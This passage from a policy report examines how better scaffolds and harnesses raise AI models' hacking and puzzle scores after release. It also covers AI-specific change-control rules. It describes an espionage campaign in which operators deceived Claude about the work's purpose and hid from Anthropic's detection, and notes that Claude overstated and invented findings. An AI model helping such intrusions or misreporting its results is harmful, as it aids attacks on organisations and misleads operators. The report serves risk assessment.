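| Mythos Preview | Coached | 38 | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | Bare | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Coached | 32 | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7 | Bare | 24 | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| Opus 4.7 | Coached | 27 | 12 | 0 | $46 |
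| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bare | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | $20 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran its own code on 18 bugs without help. The eight public models did so on none with the basic harness, and the best alternative harness added one. Lee and Brumley conclude that the gap between models is much larger than the effect of the harness. They also doubt that longer runs would have closed the gap, since the weaker models often stalled before using all their turns.

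The harness made little difference at full code execution, the highest level. Coaching seems to have reduced Mythos Preview's count there by two bugs, but a difference that small could be chance, because on a typical one of its 18 successes only two of the three runs reached that level. The harness mattered more at lower levels. Coaching raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, and the number on which Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox from 21 to 27. Coaching could therefore have pushed a model past a capability threshold set at control inside the sandbox, but it would have barely affected a threshold set at full code execution.

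Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with coaching at every level it had reached. This may be partly because about three times as many of its runs ended early due to errors in the connection to Google's service. Still, the reminders that helped GPT-5.5 did not help Gemini, and Lee and Brumley advise against assuming that coaching that helps one model will help another. An outsider's success with one company's model is therefore a reason for other companies to run tests, but only weak evidence of what those tests will find.

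GPT-5.5's single success with Codex came in one of three runs, for $17.80, on a bug where it had stopped one step short of running its own code in the bare setup. It would have been wrong to conclude in a release assessment that GPT-5.5 could not do this at all, and the software needed to show that came from OpenAI itself. The cost also fell to about a fifth of the bare setup's, which matters to an attacker even where the score stays the same.

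ExploitBench and Naptime conflict less than their headline results suggest, because Lee and Brumley's bare runner already provides nearly everything that Naptime added to Meta's prompt. It lets the model search the source code, run and debug the program, check its answers and start again. Their experiment therefore measures what coaching adds once a model has good tools, not what the tools add.

Lee and Brumley also did not try a scaffold that specialists had designed for this kind of attack. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, suggests that such a scaffold can add something. On its benchmark of known security flaws, Codex succeeded on 38.4 percent of tasks at its default token limit and 45.8 percent with four times as many tokens. The study's own scaffold, in which one agent analyses the code and another attacks the running program, reached 59.3 percent. Codex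 scored 46.3 percent when given the same token budget as that scaffold, so tokens account for about 8 points of the 21-point gap between Codex's default score and the scaffold's. The other 13 points measure the value of the scaffold only if both systems used the same model. The comparison also comes from the team that built the scaffold, which had more reason to improve its own system than Codex.

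### Puzzles under different harnesses

Security results are hard to compare, partly because researchers have good reasons not to publish every detail. Better methods for solving ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, endanger nobody, so people can compete openly to find them. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

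In February 2026 a system by Johan Land, an independent developer, scored 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Land built it on released models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 two months earlier, it reported 52.9 percent for the standard version and 54.2 percent for the more expensive Pro version. Land therefore added nearly 19 points to the better of the two scores without access to the weights. The ability measured here is harmless, but a release assessment has to allow for similar gains in harmful ones.

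A larger gap appeared in September 2026, but it was not an outsider's discovery. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the benchmark that puts models in interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during a long task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) on the day of the model's release.

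ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the comparable figure because the Standard harness doesn't favour any provider. If each company brought its own software, a difference between two scores could come from the software rather than the models. That is a good reason to use the 62.7 percent for ranking models, but a risk assessor needs to know what users will be able to do. The 99.9 percent may be the better guide to that if customers can use the same features. A developer should know both numbers before release. If an outsider later got Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, OpenAI would already have known that this was possible.

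### What governs the size of the gain

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when starting scores differ, since a model that starts at 60 percent can gain at most 40 points. The table below therefore gives the share of original failures that the better method turned into successes. Each row keeps the same model or agent and changes the method or the budget.

| Model and test | Starting method | Better method | Result | Failures removed |
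|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | Original agent, 1 attempt | Palisade's agent, 5 attempts | 26 to 79 of 85 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, InterCode-CTF | 1 attempt, 20 rounds | Model rewrites its prompt, 8 GPU-hours | 0.58 to above 0.81 | Over 55% |
| GPT-5.5, ExploitBench, control inside sandbox | Bare runner | Coaching | 13 to 22 of 41 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, ExploitBench, own code | Bare runner | Codex | 0 to 1 of 41 | 2% |
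| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench, own code | Bare runner | Coaching | 18 to 16 of 41 | None |
| Codex, AgentXploit's benchmark | Default token limit | Four times the tokens | 38.4% to 45.8% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | 62.7% to 99.9% | Over 99% |

The quality of the starting method explains much of the pattern among the security tests. GPT-4o began with an agent that remembered only its last five steps and often ran out of turns before it could submit a flag. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview began with a capable set of tools. Several small handicaps can add up to a large one, which is why Palisade's engineers lost only a few exercises when they removed any one improvement but gained dozens from all of them together. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine test settings, each letting the model show 95 percent of what it could otherwise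 do. If the effects are independent, 0.95^9, or about 63 percent, remains. At 90 percent each, only 39 percent remains. Real settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a bad choice of another, so these figures are not estimates of the actual loss.

Weak starting methods are probably common in published research, though nobody knows exactly how common. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether the model's reasoning was switched on, and in abstracts the figure was 2.2 percent. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a setting.

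The models in these papers also tend to be out of date. On an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure often depends on guesses about when the tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. Their sample consists of academic papers, and developers' release tests may be better. But a regulator who relies on the academic literature to judge a released model should expect it to understate what users can do.

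A model also has to be strong enough to use the help. When Turtayev and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in their best agent, it solved 71 exercises instead of 81. On ExploitBench, the small Haiku 4.5 never gained control inside the sandbox, with or without coaching. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level well before it had used up its budget, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Better elicitation helps most when a model can already do each part of a task but fails to put the parts together. A scaffold that did nothing for last year's model may therefore work well with its successor. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

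A larger token budget helps most where the model can check its own work and correct its mistakes. On AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, where the models had no tools for checking their medical advice, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. An attacker will also stop paying at some point. AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. An attacker who watches costs would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but one with plenty of money and a single valuable target may go well beyond it.

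Finally, a benchmark can show gains only while some of its tasks remain unsolved. Palisade's best agent left four exercises unsolved on InterCode-CTF, so a better scaffold could add at most five points. Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for improvement. If a developer's model already scores this high in its release tests, outsiders who later use the same benchmark will report hardly any change, however much their methods have improved. The developer needs to keep harder tasks that the model still fails, so that it can tell whether a new scaffold has made the model more dangerous.

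## An espionage campaign run through Claude Code, 2025

People who build scaffolds to break into computers don't publish their test scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned of one in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were running it through Claude accounts. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state.

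### A released model in a new framework

The group started with software anyone could get. Anthropic sold access to both Claude and Claude Code, its agent product, which lets the model write and run code over many steps. The network scanners, password crackers and other security tools were mostly open-source programs that companies use to test their own defences. The group connected these tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol, a public standard that lets models use external software.

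The group itself contributed the software that coordinated all this. It split an attack into small technical jobs, handed them to several copies of Claude and used the results to choose the next job. It also recorded each attack's progress, so work on a target could resume days later without an operator reconstructing what had been done. The operators also deceived the model about the purpose of the work and hid their activity from Anthropic's detection systems. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they changed the model's weights.

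An attack began when a human operator gave Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. An operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems, searched databases and sorted the contents by value to an intelligence service. An operator decided what to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six such human decisions.

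The framework gave Claude much the same kind of feedback that Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic wrote that the group's development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

### What the 80 to 90 percent covers

Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the steps of the attacks themselves. It also gave timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the working time in these examples was about 1 to 14 percent.

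These figures don't include the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the whole system, and people had to do it. Once the framework was built, though, the group could use it on one target after another. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. A risk assessor needs to consider both the skill needed to build such a framework, which limits who can start, and the operator's time, which limits how many targets they can then attack.

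It is hard to say how much of the result came from the framework and how much from better models. Klein said that in March 2025 hackers were copying text back and forth between a chatbot and their own tools. After Claude Code came out, he said, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September one group had automated most of an attack. But the models were also improving over the same period, and Anthropic's evaluations had shown their cyber abilities doubling in six months. Its report on the campaign doesn't name the version of Claude that the group used, so outsiders can't repeat the work with the same model and a simpler scaffold.

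### About thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. CyberScoop confused the targets with the victims when it reported at the start of its article that 30 or more organisations were breached.

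Claude made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anyone can test a password by trying it, but judging whether a document is secret takes someone who knows the subject. Anthropic considered the need to check everything an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

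The operators' checks may also have made the model more effective, because a person who spends a few minutes discarding a false result can stop an agent from wasting hours on it. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about five months after detecting the campaign, completed less than a third of the steps on average when it worked alone in AISI's simulated intrusion with 10 million tokens. This is only a loose comparison with the campaign, since the group's real targets may have been easier to break into than AISI's simulated network. None of the security benchmarks discussed so far measures what a model can do when people check its work in this way.

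### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had claimed too much. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure is the model's share of the work, not its success rate. Naptime and Palisade's agent show that a specialised scaffold can get results that ordinary users of the same model don't see. Tentler could still be right that the estimate is too high, and Anthropic published no logs that would settle the question.

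Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can search for on their own networks. He added that the techniques were all standard and that existing security products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. That helps the defenders who received them, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont about the techniques, but claims that one operator could apply known methods to many targets at once.

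Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks the AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". For example, a scanner can list hundreds of services on a network without a language model. Her doubt is probably the most important one for a risk assessment. Ars Technica similarly asked whether the group would have got into more systems using traditional methods. Anthropic's report has no comparison that would answer either question.

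There were also doubts about who was responsible. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would risk likely detection by using an American company's service when it could build its own. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen. In support of the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped at weekends. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation as made without evidence, according to The Debrief's *Anthropic's First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front*. Knowing who was responsible would help in estimating how many other groups might have the skill to build such a framework, but it has little bearing on what Claude could do inside this one.

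### How Anthropic responded

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in its models, described the response to Congress on 17 December. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The company uses classifiers, which automatically flag suspicious use, and rules that search for known patterns. One of these raised an alert, and people then investigated.

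The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first attack. Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. During and after the investigation, it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and extended its detection to cover this pattern of attack. It also began prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks and shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories.

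All of these measures concern safeguards. In its November report and Graham's prepared statement, Anthropic did not mention rerunning the model's release tests or revising its conclusions about the model's abilities. The closest it came was saying that the attack had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", and it gave no further detail. It may have reassessed the model without publishing the reassessment.

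Anthropic's next general review of risk, the *Risk Report* (2026) from February, was not designed for reassessing a model after misuse. It rates four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Hacking by users is not among them, and an appendix leaves the monitoring of AI use in cyberattacks to the company's threat intelligence research. Anthropic publishes its analysis of dangerous abilities in a system card each time it releases a model, so misuse of an existing model doesn't by itself lead to a new card.

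Changing only the safeguards could still have been reasonable. Graham testified that Anthropic's models had begun to beat people in some hacking competitions in 2025, so the company already knew they were good at hacking. If its release assessment had assumed that a skilled group could get this much out of Claude, the campaign showed that the safeguards had failed, not that Anthropic had underestimated the model's capability. But Anthropic also wrote that it had been struck by how quickly these abilities had developed at scale, which suggests that it had expected too little in at least one respect. It could have tested this by building a similar framework and running it on simulated networks, with and without an operator. Such a test would also have partly answered Easterly.

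Anthropic handled later cases in much the same way. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the company disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared what it had learned where appropriate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, single operators were by then attacking dozens of victims in parallel, and some breaches took two to three hours. Anthropic said that a year earlier this would have required teams of skilled people.

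Cyber ability did affect a release decision in 2026, but the evidence came from tests before release. A commentary on a later company report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes tests in which a model called Mythos 5 showed a large increase in offensive ability. Anthropic held the model back from general release until it had stronger safeguards, then offered the same weights under the name Fable 5, with broader blocking of harmful requests.

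### Usage monitoring and published research

The campaign gave Anthropic evidence that no benchmark could have provided. The targets were real organisations with their own defences, and the operators had a purpose and some patience. This well-resourced group found Claude useful enough to build a framework around it.

Monitoring can also show which kinds of elicitation attackers use. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the more dangerous users stood out by how they orchestrated the model's work, and no longer by their technical skill. Developers could start with that finding when choosing which scaffolds to include in their release tests. However, the sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and those it missed may work differently.

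A benchmark result is much easier to interpret than evidence from monitoring, especially when the researchers also rerun the old method, as Glazunov and Brand did. Anthropic saw the requests to Claude, but not everything the operators did on their own machines or with other companies' models. It also couldn't see how the same group would have done against the same targets without Claude. Monitoring can therefore show that a model is contributing to real attacks and still give a poor estimate of g, the gain from better elicitation.

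It also works only on hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls or contracts for. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers "had to use our systems". If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, its developer would have had no requests to examine. Published research can cover both kinds of model, and for an open-weight model it may be the only early warning, unless a victim works out what was behind an attack.

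Monitoring detects misuse only after someone has tried to do harm, and in this case a few attempts had already succeeded. Researchers can find a dangerous method before anyone uses it against a real target, but publishing it in full also informs attackers. Published findings reach every developer and regulator at once, whereas a company that runs its own monitoring decides whom to tell and when. Anthropic informed the authorities and some partners early but did not tell the public for about two months. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the published report when it asked the company to testify.

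The two kinds of finding also lead to different responses. After a monitoring alert, the developer can ban accounts and warn victims. The case can then look closed, even though the model can still do everything it did for the group. A benchmark result leaves the developer with no accounts to ban, so a developer that takes the result seriously has to revisit its assessment of the model.

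## Advance approval of changes to medical devices

Makers of medical devices face a related problem, because their software often changes after a regulator has approved it. A company that sells software for reading X-rays will want to retrain it on new images, and each retrained version may behave differently from the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. The manufacturer must generally make a new submission to FDA when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. To avoid a full review of every update, FDA can approve a set of future changes together with the device, and updates that stay within the limits stated in advance need no new approval.

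FDA described this arrangement in an April 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning software and called it a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. In December 2024, FDA finalised its guidance on what a plan should contain, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

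Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues looked at devices with AI features between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from more makes of scanner, or improving results for one group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it will release updates, whether they will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same ones. Every change must keep the device within its intended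 use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer sets its pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up unnoticed, each too small to fail a test on its own. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

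The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The combined effect needs its own assessment because changes can reinforce each other, as the scaffold and the repeated attempts did in Glazunov and Brand's memory corruption tests.

A manufacturer making a change the plan doesn't list has to follow the ordinary rules, which probably require a new submission if the change is significant. The same probably applies if it makes a listed change but departs from the protocol, for example by using a different method to establish the correct answers. Departing from an approved plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Amending the plan generally requires a new submission too.

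### An example with chest X-rays

One of FDA's hypothetical devices checks hospital patients' chest X-rays and flags those that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist can read them first. Its plan allows the manufacturer to support more X-ray machines and to retrain the model to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it catches. FDA gives the sensitivities only as letters, so suppose the original device catches 80 percent and the plan requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the retrained model's sensitivity to reach 90 percent.

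The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 200 new X-rays with misplaced tubes. The model catches 186 of them, or 93 percent. The interval is roughly

0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) = 0.93 ± 0.035

The lower end is 89.5 percent, so the new version fails. If the plan had specified 400 X-rays and the model had caught 372, the sensitivity would again be 93 percent, but the lower end would be about 90.5 percent and the version would pass. The manufacturer has to fix the number of X-rays in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding them until the version passed. If the version passes and works equally well on the new machines, the manufacturer updates the labelling, documents the change and releases the version without asking FDA again.

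In FDA's example, the manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to recognise a pneumothorax, a pocket of air around the lung that can make it collapse. The model does this as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. FDA would still require a new submission before the manufacturer added the feature, because the plan doesn't mention it.

Another of FDA's examples comes closer to the discovery of an unexpected ability. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining the model, the manufacturer notices that it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's authorised uses, which requires a new submission. If a hospital had noticed the same ability in a device that nobody had retrained, the manufacturer would have had no change to submit unless it decided to advertise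 the ability.

### Findings about an unchanged device

Suppose a radiologist discovers that the feeding tube software misses most misplaced tubes when the patient is lying on one side. The manufacturer hasn't changed the device, so its plan gives it nothing to do. Other parts of US device law may apply:

| Rule | What starts it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports (Part 803 of FDA's device regulations) | The manufacturer learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again | A report to FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
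| Reports of corrections and removals (Part 806) | The manufacturer fixes or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health | A report to FDA within 10 working days |
| Ordered surveillance (section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | FDA issues an order, for instance because a device's failure would probably have serious health consequences | The manufacturer proposes a study and carries it out once FDA approves it |
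| Ordered recall (section 518(e) of the same Act) | FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death | FDA orders the manufacturer to stop distribution and warn users, and can then order a recall |

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Under Part 803, information from any source can start the 30-day reporting period, so a letter from the radiologist could be enough. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or to perform as intended, and the missed tubes could well count as one. But discovering that the software can do more than its manufacturer claimed would normally not count, and the manufacturer would have nothing to report unless the extra ability contributed to an injury.

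This is a serious limitation in applying these rules to AI models, because an elicitation gain is a discovery of extra ability, which can happen without any injury or malfunction. A reporting duty modelled on Part 803 might have covered the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, if lawmakers had counted a break-in as an injury. It would not have covered Naptime's perfect score on Meta's benchmark, since nobody was hurt and GPT-4 Turbo hadn't malfunctioned.

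A change control plan includes some monitoring. FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will respond to previously unknown risks and whether they can return devices to an earlier version, but both concern what happens after an update. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees a similar gap in FDA's quality rules. Under those rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a device that uses generative AI may get worse without any distinct change.

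### FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. In October, US and UK officials were still discussing what the rules for such products should be, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

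Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA suggests retesting devices periodically, whether or not anyone has changed them, having clinicians review samples of their output, and watching for declining performance. In return for such monitoring, FDA might accept more uncertainty when it first authorises a device. Lenz points out that FDA has suggested a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

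Periodic tests would catch a device that had got worse, but they would catch an elicitation gain only if the testers also updated their methods. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's old prompt, GPT-4 Turbo still scored close to zero, and repeating that test every year would have given the same result if OpenAI had not changed the model. FDA's proposed tests include adversarial prompts meant to push a device outside its permitted scope, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. Testers who kept adding newly published prompts would have some chance of finding what outsiders had found.

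The FDA would test the finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone" (a foundation model is a general model that other companies build products on). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the product can change through its prompts, the information it retrieves and the software that coordinates its steps, as well as through the model itself. A manufacturer that put a new scaffold around the same weights would therefore have changed its device. AI developers could sensibly treat their own products the same way.

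The device's manufacturer often doesn't control the foundation model, so FDA asks how it should detect changes made by the model's developer. One possibility is a voluntary, confidential file on the model that FDA could consult when reviewing devices built on it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how this would let the developer contribute without taking on responsibility for any particular device. FDA would like the file to include known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. A commitment to pass on new elicitation findings would fit well there too, because a device manufacturer may not follow research on hacking or prompting. But FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and a voluntary file would add little incentive.

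### The European counterpart

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in areas such as hiring and education. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must make sure it passes a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

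The European rule often requires less outside scrutiny than FDA's, because providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. It has the same gap for outside findings, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, and finding a better way to use an unchanged system doesn't change it. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and Article 43(4) doesn't apply to those models as such.

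### How far the analogy reaches

A developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for its own changes. Suppose it expects to raise the token limit per run from 10 million to 50 million. The plan would state the new limit and require the developer to repeat its hacking tests at 50 million tokens, with a pass mark chosen beforehand. It would also include an assessment of the higher limit combined with other planned changes, such as a new tool for running code. An increase of this size changed the results of AISI's cyber tests, so the developer would learn about a real part of g before its customers did.

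But the pass mark would be much harder to verify than the one for X-rays. The device manufacturer has to show that its software catches at least 90 percent of misplaced tubes, and the software's results on a representative sample of X-rays are good evidence of that. The developer has to show that nobody can raise its model's ability above the threshold T. A low score with one scaffold is weak evidence of that, no matter how many tasks the test includes, because someone may build a better scaffold. A larger sample reduces the measurement error, e, but not the uncertainty about g.

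FDA can also judge a change against the device's intended use. For example, it can rule that detecting a collapsed lung falls outside a plan for feeding tubes. But people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never listed, so a plan based on approved uses would either leave out most of what customers do or permit nearly everything. The developer could instead base the plan on dangerous abilities and allow any change that kept the model below its capability thresholds. That is more workable, but the developer would again face the difficulty of showing what a model can't do.

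Medical devices and general-purpose AI models also have different users. A radiologist has no reason to push the feeding tube software towards another purpose, and usually no means of rebuilding it. Even so, RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that FDA concedes generative AI devices may take in and produce too wide a range of material for anyone to test a representative sample. A general-purpose model has an even wider range, and some of its users look for inputs that its developer did not test.

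Users can also turn a general-purpose model into a new product. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on such a model, FDA can treat the tool as a device and hold the company responsible for seeking approval and reporting injuries. The group that built a hacking framework around Claude did not seek approval from anyone. A change control plan can bind only the company that agrees to it, and FDA can enforce the plan because it decides whether the device may be sold. If an AI developer wrote its own plan and judged its own compliance, the plan would be closer to a company policy than to an FDA approval.

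## Re-evaluation rules in developers' safety policies

Several AI developers have written safety policies for their models. A typical policy names dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. The policies differ in what would make the developer retest a model after release.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. For about sixteen months, the policy had a clause that nearly covered outside findings.

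### Anthropic's six-month clause

The clause arrived with version 2.0 in October 2024 and was still there in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment, "on both new and existing models, as needed". The purpose was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had assessed in full. Either of two conditions was enough:

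1. The model had improved on automated tests of risky abilities by "4x or more in Effective Compute".
2. "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

If a model met either condition, Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

Effective compute works much like the compute-equivalent gain. A model has gained 4x if it does as well as the older model would have done with four times the training compute. An unchanged model can't meet that condition, but it can meet the second, which is six months of accumulated improvements. A footnote gives better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples. Anthropic counted the six months on the calendar because it had no way to measure the effect of such improvements, so a released model could qualify for a new assessment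 before anyone had demonstrated a gain.

Suppose Anthropic fully assessed a model on 1 January, and an outside team published a scaffold as effective as Naptime on 1 February. The second condition would be met on 1 July, and the assessment would finish around 1 August, six months after publication. If the team had published on 1 June, the wait would have been two months. The delay depended on the date of the finding, regardless of how much the scaffold improved the model's performance. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order an assessment sooner but was not obliged to.

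The policy links to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which suggests how much elicitation can improve a model in six months. Most of the techniques in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. If Anthropic had counted elicitation on the same scale as training, one typical technique would have met the first condition. The comparison is rough because Anthropic calculated effective compute from the performance of pretrained models.

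The clause is also unclear about older models. Anthropic compared each model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". If the company had assessed a stronger model in March, it could have argued in July that a model from January needed no new test. That would often be reasonable, since a stronger model can usually make better use of a scaffold. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, so the newer model's results could understate some of the older one's abilities.

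### What the assessment had to show

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after a model's main training, including elicitation and fine-tuning. Anthropic called a technique widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The release claim therefore allowed for ordinary progress in elicitation but did not cover surprising advances. It is doubtful that the framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign would have counted as widely accessible, since building it was the hardest part of the operation.

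Testers had to work on versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide an ability. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use, and to include any outside evaluations of the model or of similar models. An outsider's result could therefore affect an assessment already under way, but it could not start one without the Responsible Scaling Officer.

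Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation. The forecasts were informal, but they only had to cover the time until the next round of tests. With a new assessment every six months, the later gain g in the release claim m + e + g < T only has to cover the next six months. If nobody tests the model again, g has to cover the whole time it stays in use.

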